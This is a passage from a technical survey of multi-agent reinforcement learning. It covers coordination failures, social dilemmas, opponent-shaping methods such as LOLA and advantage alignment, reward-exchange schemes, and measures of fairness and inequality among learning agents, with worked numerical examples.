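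Recent algorithms still suffer from relative overgeneralisation. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) tests teams on a selection task with an added penalty for agents that fail to coordinate. The success of every baseline algorithm dropped substantially, while a method that lets each agent's choice depend on the others' choices still performed well. The task was designed to provoke the problem, so the results don't show how often it matters in practice.

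### Tilting learning towards the better equilibrium

The usual correction is to make the agents optimistic, so that they give less weight to bad results a teammate may have caused. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists several such methods. Distributed Q-learning keeps the best result an action has produced and ignores worse ones. Lenient learning gives bad results little weight early in training and more weight later.

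Hysteretic Q-learning uses two learning rates, a high one when results are better than expected and a low one when they are worse. If the low rate is a tenth of the high one and the partner acts at random, the estimate for lifting the crate settles around 6.7, where the upward and downward corrections balance, and the estimate for moving boxes around 3.3. With equal rates the estimates were −3.3 and −0.7, so the asymmetry reverses the ranking and the robots start practising the lift.

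Zhang and colleagues replace such rules of thumb with a formula that has a single setting, β. In a one-round game, it ranks an agent's actions by

(1/β) log E[e^(βr)]

where r is the shared reward and E is the average over the teammates' actions. When β is close to 0 this is the ordinary average, and when β is very large it approaches the best possible result. At β = 0.2 the crate scores 4.7 and the boxes 2.1. In their experiments on cooperative benchmarks, this approach coordinated more reliably than ordinary learning or the earlier optimistic methods.

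In Pareto Actor-Critic, the method that Christianos and colleagues propose, each agent scores its own actions during training as if the others will respond in the way that is best for it. The scores come from a central network that estimates the value of every combination of actions. In the stag hunt, an agent therefore values stag at 4 and hare at 3, even if its partner currently hunts only hares. The method found the best equilibrium in all 21 distinct two-agent, two-action games in which the agents agree on the best outcome. It was also the only one of eight algorithms to solve all three of the more complex tasks in the study.

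Pareto Actor-Critic needs approximations for large teams because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. It also needs a central network during training, which competing owners might not accept. An optimistic learner can also mistake luck for coordination, because an action that occasionally yields a high reward by chance looks the same as one that yields a high reward when the partner cooperates.

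Most importantly, optimistic learning works only when agents want the same outcome. In the fishing game, the highest possible reward is 5 for grabbing and 3 for holding back, so an optimistic fisher grabs. Social dilemmas need different learning rules or incentives.

In a repeated dilemma, the speed of learning can also affect which equilibrium the agents reach. Suppose A always defects and B plays grim trigger in the game that Martucci and colleagues study. Each agent's best reply is to adopt the other's rule, so the outcome depends on who switches first. If both change rules abruptly, each is equally likely to switch first. If they adjust their value estimates gradually (a "soft" update), the agent with more to gain tends to switch first.

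Soft updates can therefore help or hurt. Abrupt updates lead to grim trigger from a quarter of all starting points. Martucci and colleagues prove that with soft updates the share is between 1/16 and 3/4, depending on the payoffs and settings. Engineers normally choose soft updates to stabilise training, so they may select an equilibrium unintentionally.

### How bad is a stable point?

Both fishers grabbing and both hunters chasing hares are stable and worse than an attainable alternative, but the alternatives differ. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, offer a grading that makes the difference precise. They call an outcome locally stable if neither agent can gain by a small change to its own strategy, and they compare outcomes by the sum of the agents' payoffs. Each grade includes the ones below it:

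| Grade | What must exist |
|---|---|
| 1 | A locally stable outcome that is worse than the best possible outcome |
| 2 | A locally stable outcome that is worse than another locally stable outcome |
| 3 (strict) | A Nash equilibrium that is worse than another locally stable outcome |

The one-round fishing game falls only in the mildest grade, because mutual restraint isn't stable. The stag hunt is a strict dilemma because both outcomes are equilibria and one is worse. The repeated fishing game also becomes a strict dilemma once the agents are patient and can remember past rounds, because grim trigger then gives them a better equilibrium that they may fail to reach.

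The grade can help a designer decide where to intervene. If the better outcome is stable, a different starting point or learning rule may be enough to reach it, and the agents will then stay there without further help. Otherwise, the designer has to change the rewards, the information or the rules of the game.

In Wolfe and Plotkin's example, two foragers start at a small food source and don't know about a larger one some distance away. Each has a fixed tendency to explore, and they share the food whenever they are in the same place. In one setting, the larger source is worth 2.1 times the smaller one and lies four steps away. It is then a Nash equilibrium for both foragers to explore, but this yields 84% of the payoff of the best stable outcome, in which one explores and the other stays. Foragers that adjusted their tendencies in small steps reached the worse equilibrium from 83% of starting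 points.

Strict dilemmas were much less common than mild ones in this model. Across the settings Wolfe and Plotkin tried, about nine in ten of the equilibria in which both foragers explored were the best stable outcomes available. A stable outcome that falls short of the ideal almost always exists, so finding one is not very informative by itself.

### When learning does not settle

Learning doesn't always reach a stable point, but it does in potential games, such as the fishing game and the stag hunt, if agents improve one at a time. In these games, a single function rises whenever one agent improves its own reward. The agents can't cycle, because the function would have to come back down. The stable point they reach can still be bad for them as a group. In the one-round fishing game, the function rises from 0 when both hold back to 2 when one grabs and 3 when both do, while the agents'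 total reward falls from 6 to 5 to 2.

Games of pure conflict generally have no such function. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays rock too often teaches its opponent to play paper, which teaches the agent to play scissors, and so on. Garrido-Merchán simulates two learners that shift probability towards actions that have given high rewards. They start close to the equilibrium, where both play each action a third of the time, with one learner playing rock with probability 0.4. After 2,000 steps that probability is 0.14 and the pair is much further from equilibrium. Their current strategies keep circling outwards, although their strategies averaged over time approach the equilibrium.

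In 2003 the game theorists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game if it ignores the past and doesn't use the other agents' payoffs. The result covers rules that use an agent's own payoffs and the others' current behaviour. Adding memory and randomness makes some further guarantees possible, so the theorem doesn't rule out all independent learning.

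Cycling is easy to miss because rewards can stay flat while the strategies keep changing. In the rock-paper-scissors simulation, both learners' average reward stays near zero. Jiralerspong and Gidel suggest a better check, which is to freeze all the trained agents except one and train a new agent to replace that one. If the new agent earns much more than the agent it replaced, the group had not reached an equilibrium. Two hare hunters would still pass this test, even though their equilibrium is a poor one, because a new agent that hunts stag alone gets nothing.

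## Methods for getting learners out of social dilemmas

In a social dilemma, the gradient of an agent's own payoff leads it towards the selfish action, so improving its optimisation doesn't help. Researchers have tried changing the learning rule, letting agents pay or penalise each other, replacing the reward agents learn from, and changing the population they learn in.

### Accounting for the other agent's next step

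An independent learner ignores how its actions will affect what the other agent learns. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that accounts for this effect. LOLA started a line of work called opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its updates partly to steer what the others learn.

Suppose A's policy has a single parameter x and B's has a single parameter y. LOLA assumes that B is about to take an ordinary gradient step

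Δy = η ∂V_B/∂y

where η is B's learning rate. A tries to raise its return after that step, which for a small step is approximately

V_A(x, y) + Δy ∂V_A/∂y

A controls x, and x affects Δy. Taking the slope with respect to x gives

∂V_A/∂x + η (∂V_A/∂y)(∂²V_B/∂x∂y)

An independent learner follows only the first term. LOLA's extra term multiplies how much A gains when y rises by how much raising x increases B's learning step in y. LOLA ignores any effect of x on ∂V_A/∂y.

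In the one-round fishing game, looking ahead like this makes things worse. If p and q are the probabilities that A and B hold back, the slope of B's expected payoff in q is −(p + 1), so B moves faster towards grabbing when A holds back more. The extra term from looking ahead is −η(4 − p), which pushes A further towards grabbing.

Memory reverses this, because A can then make B's reward depend on B's own behaviour. In a simpler fishing game, an agent that holds back loses 1 and gives the other 2. B holds back with probability y. A holds back with probability a if B has just grabbed, and a + r if B has just held back, so r measures how strongly A reciprocates. On average B earns 2(a + ry) − y per round, which has slope 2r − 1 in y. B therefore learns to hold back if r is above 1/2 and to grab if r is below 1/2.

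An independent learner ignores this. A earns 2y − (a + ry), which has slope −y with respect to r, so A learns to stop reciprocating. LOLA adds 2η(2 − r) to this slope. If r starts at 0 and y is 1/2, the total slope is 4η − 1/2, and A learns to reciprocate if η is above 1/8. Below that, B learns too slowly for A to benefit from reciprocating.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma that pays −1 each per round for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, two naive (independent) learners averaged −1.98, while two LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, LOLA's average fell to −1.17. A further comparison also paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner. The table gives the reward per round of the agent named on the left.

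| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent's owner would do better choosing LOLA, whichever learning rule the other agent's owner chose. A more elaborate agent, which assumed that its opponent was using LOLA, earned only −1.17 against a LOLA agent, so the extra level of modelling brought no benefit. Foerster and colleagues left open whether a global search could find a way to exploit LOLA.

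LOLA needs the other agent's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, which is its biggest practical obstacle. In the Coin Game, each of two agents has its own colour. An agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but loses 2 points whenever the other agent picks up a coin of the first agent's colour. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer each other's parameters from behaviour.

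LOLA is also inconsistent when both agents use it, because each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself. As a result, LOLA can fail to stay at stable points where ordinary learners would settle. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes this failure to agents pushing ahead because they expect the other to respond, and finds that the part of the gradient LOLA ignores is key to making it stable.

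### Cheaper shaping, and shaping with less information

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduced shaping to a change in one number. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average from the same state, and ordinary policy-gradient methods make actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage alignment replaces A's advantage at time t with

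adv_A(t) + βγ [ Σ γ^(t−k) adv_A(k) ] adv_B(t)

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k and β sets the strength of the shaping. The bracket is a running record of how well things have gone for A. If the record is good, the extra term makes A more likely to repeat actions that help B. If it is bad, the term favours actions that hurt B. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned something close to tit-for-tat.

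The method needs no second derivatives. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's extra term can be written as a similar product of advantages. They also prove that the method's own term vanishes at any Nash equilibrium, so it won't move agents away from a good one. But always grabbing is also a Nash equilibrium, so the term won't help agents that are already there to leave it.

With more than two agents, the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) adds one such product for each of the other agents, so the extra arithmetic grows only in proportion to the size of the group. A must also estimate each of the other agents' advantages, which is harder because they depend on rewards that A may not be able to see.

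Duque and colleagues ran one of the larger tests of shaping, on a seven-agent version of the apple-harvesting game. Five copies of the trained agent shared the map with two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a heavily trained exploiter scores 1, advantage alignment scored 1.63 and the next best method 0.94. The 1.63 comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run would presumably score lower, but it is good evidence that a group can restrain itself without exploiters taking everything.

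Shaping can also be exploitative. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language models that learned to shape others reduced their own cooperation faster when the opponent was initially more cooperative. If the opponent started by defecting, they had to encourage cooperation for longer before they could exploit that opponent. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses advantage alignment to train language models, partly for its expected robustness to such exploitation.

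*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) introduced a new algorithm and proposed an explanation for why two agents that try to exploit each other end up cooperating. The algorithm's agent sees a history long enough to contain traces of the other agent's learning, and an ordinary policy gradient, without higher-order derivatives, teaches it to respond to that learning. Against a naive learner, the most profitable plan is extortion, which means rewarding the learner just enough that it becomes more cooperative, then taking more than an equal share. When two extorters meet, each makes cooperation the other's best response, and both become more cooperative.

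In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got the same effect from standard reinforcement learning. Their agents were sequence models that played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas and could see all the earlier rounds of the current game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy, which set the probability of cooperating on the first move and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

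Across ten training runs, the agents learned to cooperate. When Weis and colleagues removed the fixed opponents, or told the agents who they were playing, the agents learned to defect. Either change removes the need to work out an opponent's strategy during the game. They then tested the explanation in stages. An agent trained only on fixed opponents learned to adapt within a game. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of that agent learned to extort it. Two extorters trained against each other then moved towards cooperation.

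This method is more practical than LOLA because it needs neither the other agent's parameters nor a model of its learning. However, someone must supply a varied set of training partners, and Weis and colleagues tested the method only on the two-player prisoner's dilemma.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to serve as an agent's update rule. After each match, the network takes the agent's own experience and payoff table and outputs how much to raise or lower the probability of each action in each situation. The network is trained to maximise the agent's reward over a "lifetime" of 100 matches. The agent spends 40% of these lifetimes in self-play, 40% against naive learners, and the rest against opponents that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. Six further rounds of training add opponents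 trained to exploit the rule.

The finished rule, DUOS, has no access to an opponent's policy, parameters or rewards. It still ranked first on average in a tournament against earlier shaping methods, and first when each method played itself. The tournament covered four repeated games with two actions and the Coin Game. However, in self-play training, Lee and colleagues gave both agents the average of their two returns. The cooperation between DUOS agents is therefore partly a result of the training objective, which makes it weaker evidence that selfish agents would learn to cooperate on their own.

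### Payments between agents

Agents can change each other's rewards instead of predicting how others learn. In a scheme called MATE, they do this by exchanging tokens of fixed value. In the fishing game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a token must be worth at least 1 to make holding back the better choice. If all the rewards become ten times larger, that minimum rises to 10, but MATE cannot adjust the token's value.

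Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, replace the fixed token with a difference in rewards. Their method, DRIVE, works as follows:

1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own recent average reward minus the number it received.
3. The sender adds the lowest reply to its own reward, and each neighbour subtracts the lowest reply it has sent from its own.

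Suppose A has been grabbing while B holds back. A sends 5, and B, whose average is 0, replies −5. A then learns from a reward of 5 − 5 = 0 and B from a reward of 0 + 5 = 5, so the exchange swaps their payoffs. If both hold back or both grab, the replies are 0 in the long run and the payoffs stay the same. Against an agent that holds back, holding back now earns 3 and grabbing earns 0. Against an agent that grabs, holding back earns 5 and grabbing earns 1. Holding back therefore earns more in both cases, and this remains true if all the rewards are multiplied by the same positive number or the same amount is added to each.

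Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and apple harvesting with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE cooperated about equally well in the two largest games. They then changed the rewards in four ways, making them grow steadily to five times their original size, decay to about 2% of it, jump to ten times and rise in steps, or swing up and down while shrinking. The first three changes barely affected DRIVE, and it recovered from brief dips in the fourth. MATE got much worse in every case except steady growth in the harvesting game, and sometimes cooperated less than naive learners.

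DRIVE also scored higher than LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and the two-agent Coin Game, but Altmann and colleagues took LOLA's scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning it, so that comparison is less reliable.

The number of messages an agent handles grows in proportion to the number of its neighbours, so communication load isn't much of an obstacle. The main problem is that DRIVE relies on agents to report their rewards honestly. A selfish newcomer can grab, not report its reward, and keep the 5. Altmann and colleagues argue that a silent agent gives up the benefits of reciprocity, but in the prisoner's dilemma there are no such benefits, because the replies are always zero or negative. B could also understate its average, which would raise its own adjusted reward and lower A's. In larger groups, one honest neighbour is enough to penalise an agent that reports its reward, but nothing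 penalises an agent that stays silent. DRIVE therefore suits agents whose owners have agreed to run it, or a platform that can observe rewards directly.

### Replacing the reward, or the beliefs

A designer who controls all the agents can give them a different reward. It is easier to judge which of two finished episodes went better than to judge how much a single apple contributes to a healthy orchard. Caftory and colleagues use such comparisons between episodes in a method called Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP).

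MARP scores each finished episode on a measure of the group's success, such as the total number of apples collected. A neural network shared by all the agents predicts a reward for each observation and action. If s₁ and s₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards over two episodes, the network gives the first episode a probability of

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂))

of being the better one. Training adjusts the predictions until these probabilities match the actual rankings. Each agent meanwhile learns with PPO from the predicted reward for its own actions, without seeing the group's score.

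With MARP, PPO agents escaped the lasting collapse they had suffered on the original apple reward and harvested sustainably. In one version, which compares whole episodes, the network learned to give a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by four others. This rule fits the way apples regrow in the game, though nobody had programmed it. A second version, which compares the paths of individual agents, showed no such pattern but worked about as well.

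The evidence for MARP comes from five runs of a single game, in which a formula ranked the episodes more consistently than human judges would. MARP also does nothing about an agent that keeps learning from apples. Duque and colleagues tested a simpler version of this problem by training agents on the sum of everyone's rewards in a bargaining game. These agents did well with each other but never learned to retaliate against selfish PPO agents, which exploited them.

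A coordinator could also change what agents believe about each other instead of changing their rewards. In *Steering Noncooperative Games Through Conjecture Design* (Morri, Le Cadre and colleagues, 2025), the coordinator chooses a target outcome and gives each player a conjecture, a formula for how the others will react to that player's choice. Each player then finds its best choice on its own, as if the conjecture were true.

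Suppose two fishers choose efforts x and y, and earn x(12 − x − y) and y(12 − x − y). At the Nash equilibrium, both choose 4 and earn 16, but they would each earn 18 if both chose 3. If the coordinator tells each fisher that the other will always match their effort, the first expects to earn x(12 − 2x), which is highest at x = 3. The second reasons the same way, so both choose 3, and each sees the other matching their effort, which is consistent with the conjecture.

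Morri and colleagues prove that suitable conjectures exist under fairly mild conditions, and that the players reach the target if each one's conjectured cost function is pseudo-convex, a shape that rules out false optima. But the coordinator has to know every player's payoffs, and the conjecture is true only at the target. A fisher that tried an effort of 4.5 while the other stayed at 3 would earn 20.25 and learn that the other doesn't follow. Learners that explore are likely to try this eventually. If the two fishers were instead sellers choosing how much to produce, the same conjecture would lead them to the monopoly outcome.

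### Learning in a crowd

These changes may be unnecessary if the population is large and varied enough. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 selfish learners that all play each other. Each learner has one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates, called reciprocity, and another of cooperating after its partner defects, called forgiveness. Both start at random values, and each learner repeatedly takes a gradient step that raises its own average payoff. A learner that cooperates gives up half as much as its partner gains, as in the simpler fishing game, so cooperating again raises a learner's payoff only with partners whose reciprocity exceeds their forgiveness by more than 1/2.

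When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, the whole population came to always defect. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population reached generous tit-for-tat, in which agents almost always cooperate after cooperation and cooperate about half the time after a defection. This gives nearly the highest possible total payoff.

Cooperation depends on the slow learners. At first, defecting earns more reward against a random population, and fast learners quickly lose both their reciprocity and their forgiveness. By the time the slow learners have changed much, most of their partners are defecting. Reciprocity hardly matters against a partner that never cooperates, so the gradient now favours lower forgiveness almost entirely. Against a population of pure defectors, forgiveness falls 999 times as fast as reciprocity. The slow learners therefore stop forgiving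 but keep reciprocating, and eventually there are enough of them to make cooperation rewarding again.

Wolfe and Plotkin checked this by switching the learning rates once forgiveness had collapsed. A population with varied rates until then still went on to cooperate when they gave every agent the same, sufficiently low rate, and one with equal rates until then still ended in defection when they introduced variation. They also disturbed populations that had settled on generous tit-for-tat, running 500 simulations with varied rates and 500 with equal rates. The populations with varied rates always regained full reciprocity, but no agent regained it in those with equal rates.

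Population size also matters. With 1,000 agents, the variation in learning rates and the value of cooperation almost fully determined the outcome, whereas with 10 agents it often depended on chance. Wolfe and Plotkin cite earlier studies in which isolated pairs usually end up defecting. A little random noise in the updates also led a population with equal learning rates to cooperate, but an isolated pair with the same kind of noise still defected.

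Relying on this in a real system would be premature. Each simulated agent knows exactly how its payoff against the whole population would change, whereas a real learner would have to estimate this from a sample of partners. The agents also respond only to their partner's last move, which rules out the extortionate strategies that are so important in opponent shaping. Generous tit-for-tat also gives a newcomer no reason to cooperate. In the simpler fishing game, a newcomer that always grabs earns 1 per round, the same as it would by cooperating, while its partner loses 0.5 per round instead of gaining 1.

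## How unequal outcomes arise and how they are measured

Agents that learn to cooperate can still split the gains unevenly. Suppose three agents end up with returns of (10, 10, 10) under one set of policies and (25, 6, 5) under another. Neither outcome Pareto-dominates the other, so choosing between them means weighing one agent's gain against the others' losses.

### Scoring a split

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the returns and x̄ for their mean. The simplest welfare functions are the sum, the minimum and the product, which is also called Nash welfare. Two other common measures consider only how spread out the returns are. The first is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

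Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² x̄)

In the second outcome, the gaps between agents are 19, 20 and 1. The double sum counts each gap twice, so it equals 80, and dividing by 2 × 9 × 12 = 216 gives a Gini value of 0.37. A value of 0 means perfect equality. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) uses this formula to score how evenly language models share out tasks, and gives a value of 1 when one participant receives everything. But with n participants, the formula gives (n − 1)/n in that case, which is 0.67 for three agents, so Gini values from small groups of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

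The second is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Here it is 11.3/12 = 0.94 if the standard deviation is computed with n − 1, and 0.77 if it is computed with n.

| Measure | (10, 10, 10) | (25, 6, 5) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 36 | Second |
| Minimum | 10 | 5 | First |
| Product | 1,000 | 750 | First |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.37 | First |
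| Coefficient of variation | 0 | 0.94 | First |

Two families of welfare function have settings that control how much inequality counts. Generalised Gini welfare sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones more weight:

G = w₁x₍₁₎ + w₂x₍₂₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > wₙ > 0

The equal outcome scores higher with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 (17.5 against 14.25), but lower with weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 (27 against 30.4).

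Alpha-fairness first transforms each return and then adds up the results. The transformation is

U(x) = x^(1−α)/(1 − α), or log x when α = 1

As *FairDICE* (2025) explains, α near 0 gives the sum, α = 1 gives Nash welfare, and very large values approach the minimum. The ranking of these two outcomes changes at an α of about 0.65. Whoever sets α is making a moral choice, because mathematics doesn't determine which ranking is right.

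### What the scores leave out

Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set three requirements for a fair welfare function:

- **Impartiality:** swapping two agents' returns doesn't change the score.
- **Equity:** moving reward from a better-off agent to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, raises the score.
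- **Efficiency:** a Pareto-dominating outcome scores higher.

The sum fails on equity because a transfer between agents leaves it unchanged. The minimum fails on efficiency because it gives (10, 10, 10) and (10, 10, 20) the same score. Generalised Gini welfare meets all three criteria, and so does the product as long as every return is positive.

The Gini coefficient and the coefficient of variation don't measure efficiency. Both give (1, 1, 1) the same perfect score as (10, 10, 10). *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) notes that a plan in which nobody has any chance of a transplant has a Gini coefficient of 0. Researchers therefore usually report such measures next to a total. For example, *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports the Gini coefficient with the number of apples eaten.

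Many of these measures also depend on the zero point of the reward scale, which is often arbitrary. Suppose every agent gets an extra 100 whatever happens. The second outcome becomes (125, 106, 105), and its Gini coefficient falls from 0.37 to 0.04. The equal outcome used to have the higher product, but now the unequal one does, with 1,391,250 against 1,331,000. The rankings by sum and by minimum stay the same.

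Changing the units of one agent's rewards causes a different problem. If the first agent's rewards are a hundred times as large because its owner counts in cents instead of dollars, the product still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but the rankings from the other measures can change. No measure in the table is safe against both changes, so a fairness score means little unless the agents' rewards are comparable.

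### Roles nobody assigned

Inequality can arise even when every agent learns from the same reward. In *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, Grupen, Selman and Lee (2021) trained three pursuers to catch an evader. The reward was 50 for a capture and −0.1 for each step without one. When the pursuers were no faster than the evader, they could not catch it by chasing it in a straight line. Two of them learned to herd it towards the third, which made most of the captures even though nobody had assigned it that role.

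The division of labour was useful. The team maintained its success rate until its members were only half as fast as the evader, while pursuers rewarded only for their own captures never learned to coordinate and did much worse. All three team members received the same reward during training, so the inequality was in who made the captures. This inequality would matter if, for example, the pursuers had different owners who were paid per capture.

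Grupen and colleagues measured this with mutual information, which is how much knowing an agent's identity Z reduces uncertainty about its reward R:

I(R; Z) = H(R) − H(R | Z)

H is uncertainty, measured here in bits. Suppose one of three pursuers makes every capture. If we pick a pursuer at random, there are 0.92 bits of uncertainty about whether it made the latest capture. Knowing which pursuer we picked removes all of that uncertainty, so the score is 0.92. If each pursuer makes a third of the captures, the score is 0. However, the score also fell when the pursuers became so slow that they rarely caught anything, because they then all did equally badly.

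### Unequal abilities and positions

Agents that behave identically can earn different amounts. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a berry-harvesting game in which half the agents can move only every second turn. This puts the slower agents at a disadvantage regardless of intent.

The order of moves can also make outcomes unequal. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) uses a game in which two players want to go out together, but one prefers a film and the other a ballet. If they go together, the player whose favourite is chosen gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go separately, both get nothing. The player who commits first, the leader, gets 2 by choosing its favourite, because the other's best reply is to follow. After ten rounds with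 the same leader, the totals are 20 and 10, whereas taking turns as leader gives each player 15.

Leading can also reduce total earnings. In the earlier example of two fishers who earn x(12 − x − y) and y(12 − x − y), each earns 16 at the Nash equilibrium if they choose their efforts at the same time. If one chooses first, its best effort is 6 and the other's best reply is 3. They then earn 18 and 9, so the total falls from 32 to 27.

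How much inequality a dominant position causes depends on how the agent holding it uses it. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four language-model agents drew on a common pool. When the agents had equal positions, all six models tested split the payoffs almost evenly. In three versions of the game with a dominant agent, equality fell by an average of 4.1%, 10.2% and 20.5%, respectively. In the third, it fell by 44.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini but only 4.2% for its o3.

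### A success measure that favours some agents

Researchers can also overlook inequality because of how they judge their algorithms. Fei and Xu (2024), in *Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study agents with different attitudes to risk. Each agent maximises

(1/β) log E[e^(βR)]

where R is its total reward in an episode. This is the same kind of formula as the one behind the optimistic learners described earlier, but here β represents a preference. An agent with a positive β seeks risk, and one with a negative β avoids it.

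A standard way to judge a learning algorithm is its regret. In each episode, find the agent that could have gained the most by switching to its best reply, take the size of that gain, and add up these gains over all K episodes. Fei and Xu prove that in some games no algorithm can keep regret below roughly Φ(β\*) × H√K. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, β\* belongs to the most risk-sensitive agent, and

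Φ(β) = (e^(|β|H) − 1) / (|β|H)

In a ten-step game, this factor rises from about 1.7 for an agent with β = 0.1 to about 2,200 for one with β = 1.

An algorithm that reaches the regret bound looks nearly optimal, but the bound is so loose for the less risk-sensitive agents that the algorithm can perform badly for them. Fei and Xu call this equilibrium bias. In their example, each agent has a good action and a bad action that gives no reward, and no agent's reward depends on what the others do. An algorithm that picks the good action for the most risk-sensitive agent and the bad one for all the others still reaches the bound, even though training each agent separately would have given the others exponentially lower regret.

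They correct this by dividing each agent's potential gain by its own Φ before looking for the largest. In the ten-step game, a loss to the agent with β = 0.1 then counts about 1,300 times as much as an equal loss to the agent with β = 1. The example proves that this kind of regret can hide neglect, but because it is deliberately extreme, it is little evidence of how often ordinary algorithms neglect an agent.

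### Groups and opportunities

Equality among agents differs from fairness between groups. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Using Protected Attributes to Consider Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, define a protected attribute as one that shouldn't put an agent at a disadvantage. Their example is a road network shared by cars with human drivers and cars driven by AI, which are better at finding routes and coordinating with each other. Having a human driver is the protected attribute. They adapt three tests from research on bias in machine learning:

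| Test | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Agents with and without the attribute have the same expected reward, other things being equal |
| Conditional statistical parity | The same, within a group that shares a legitimate reason for earning more or less, such as a car's top speed |
| Counterfactual fairness | An agent's expected reward would stay the same if its attribute changed and nothing else did |

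Suppose one human-driven car earns 12 on a short route and another earns 4 on a long one, and two AI-driven cars earn the same amounts. Demographic parity holds, but the Gini coefficient is 0.25. If the human-driven cars instead earn 7 each and the AI-driven cars earn 9 each, the Gini coefficient falls to 0.06 but parity fails. A system can therefore become more equal overall while starting to disadvantage one group.

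La Malfa and colleagues measure violations of parity by adding up the differences in expected reward between matched agents. Positive and negative differences can cancel, so a total of 0 doesn't prove that parity holds. For example, if human drivers' expected reward is 3 higher than that of their matched agents on short routes and 3 lower on long ones, the total is 0 even though the rewards are unequal in both pairs.

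In the berry game, La Malfa and colleagues tested counterfactual fairness by comparing games in which every agent was slow with otherwise identical games in which none was. The test is demanding because passing it requires that slowness not disadvantage agents at all, and slow agents reach fewer berries even if nobody treats them badly.

Some researchers prefer to compare each agent's return with what that agent could have achieved. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which the second prisoner's earlier conviction adds five years to any sentence that prisoner receives. If both cooperate, the first prisoner gets one year and the second gets six. If the second betrays the first, the first gets three years and the second gets five. An agent trained to equalise raw outcomes would treat the betrayal as an improvement, because it shrinks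 the gap from five years to two.

Demir and colleagues instead place each result between the agent's own worst and best:

(result − worst) / (best − worst)

Mutual cooperation then scores 0.67 for both, and the betrayal scores 0 and 1. The method works well for identifying who is cooperating, but as a standard of fairness it accepts the five extra years as given, which the second prisoner might object to. In longer games, the method also uses the best and worst results an agent has had so far, so an agent that has never had a good opportunity can appear to be doing well.

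Other work considers how much influence each agent has over a decision. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) shows that maximising Nash welfare can leave an agent without any influence on a shared choice. Suppose one option gives two agents rewards of 10 and 0, and another gives them 9 and 10. The product of their expected rewards is highest if the group always chooses the second option, so the first agent never gets its favourite, although its reward is still close to its maximum.

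### Searching for unfair episodes

All these measures can be applied to average returns or to single episodes, and the results may differ. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two agents gets 20 and which gets 0. Both expect 10, but every episode is as unequal as possible. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a fair system should maximise the welfare of the expected returns, which treats the coin toss as perfectly fair. This makes sense for agents that play many times, because their luck evens out, but less sense for someone who takes part once.

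Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, take the stricter view and look for individual episodes in which a trained team turns unfair. They use Jain's index:

J = (Σ xᵢ)² / (n Σ xᵢ²)

Jain's fairness index is 1 if all agents' returns are equal and 1/n if one of the n agents gets everything. For returns of (25, 6, 5), it is 0.63. An episode counts as a failure if the index is at or below 0.80 in a navigation task and a pursuit task, or 0.67 in a foraging task.

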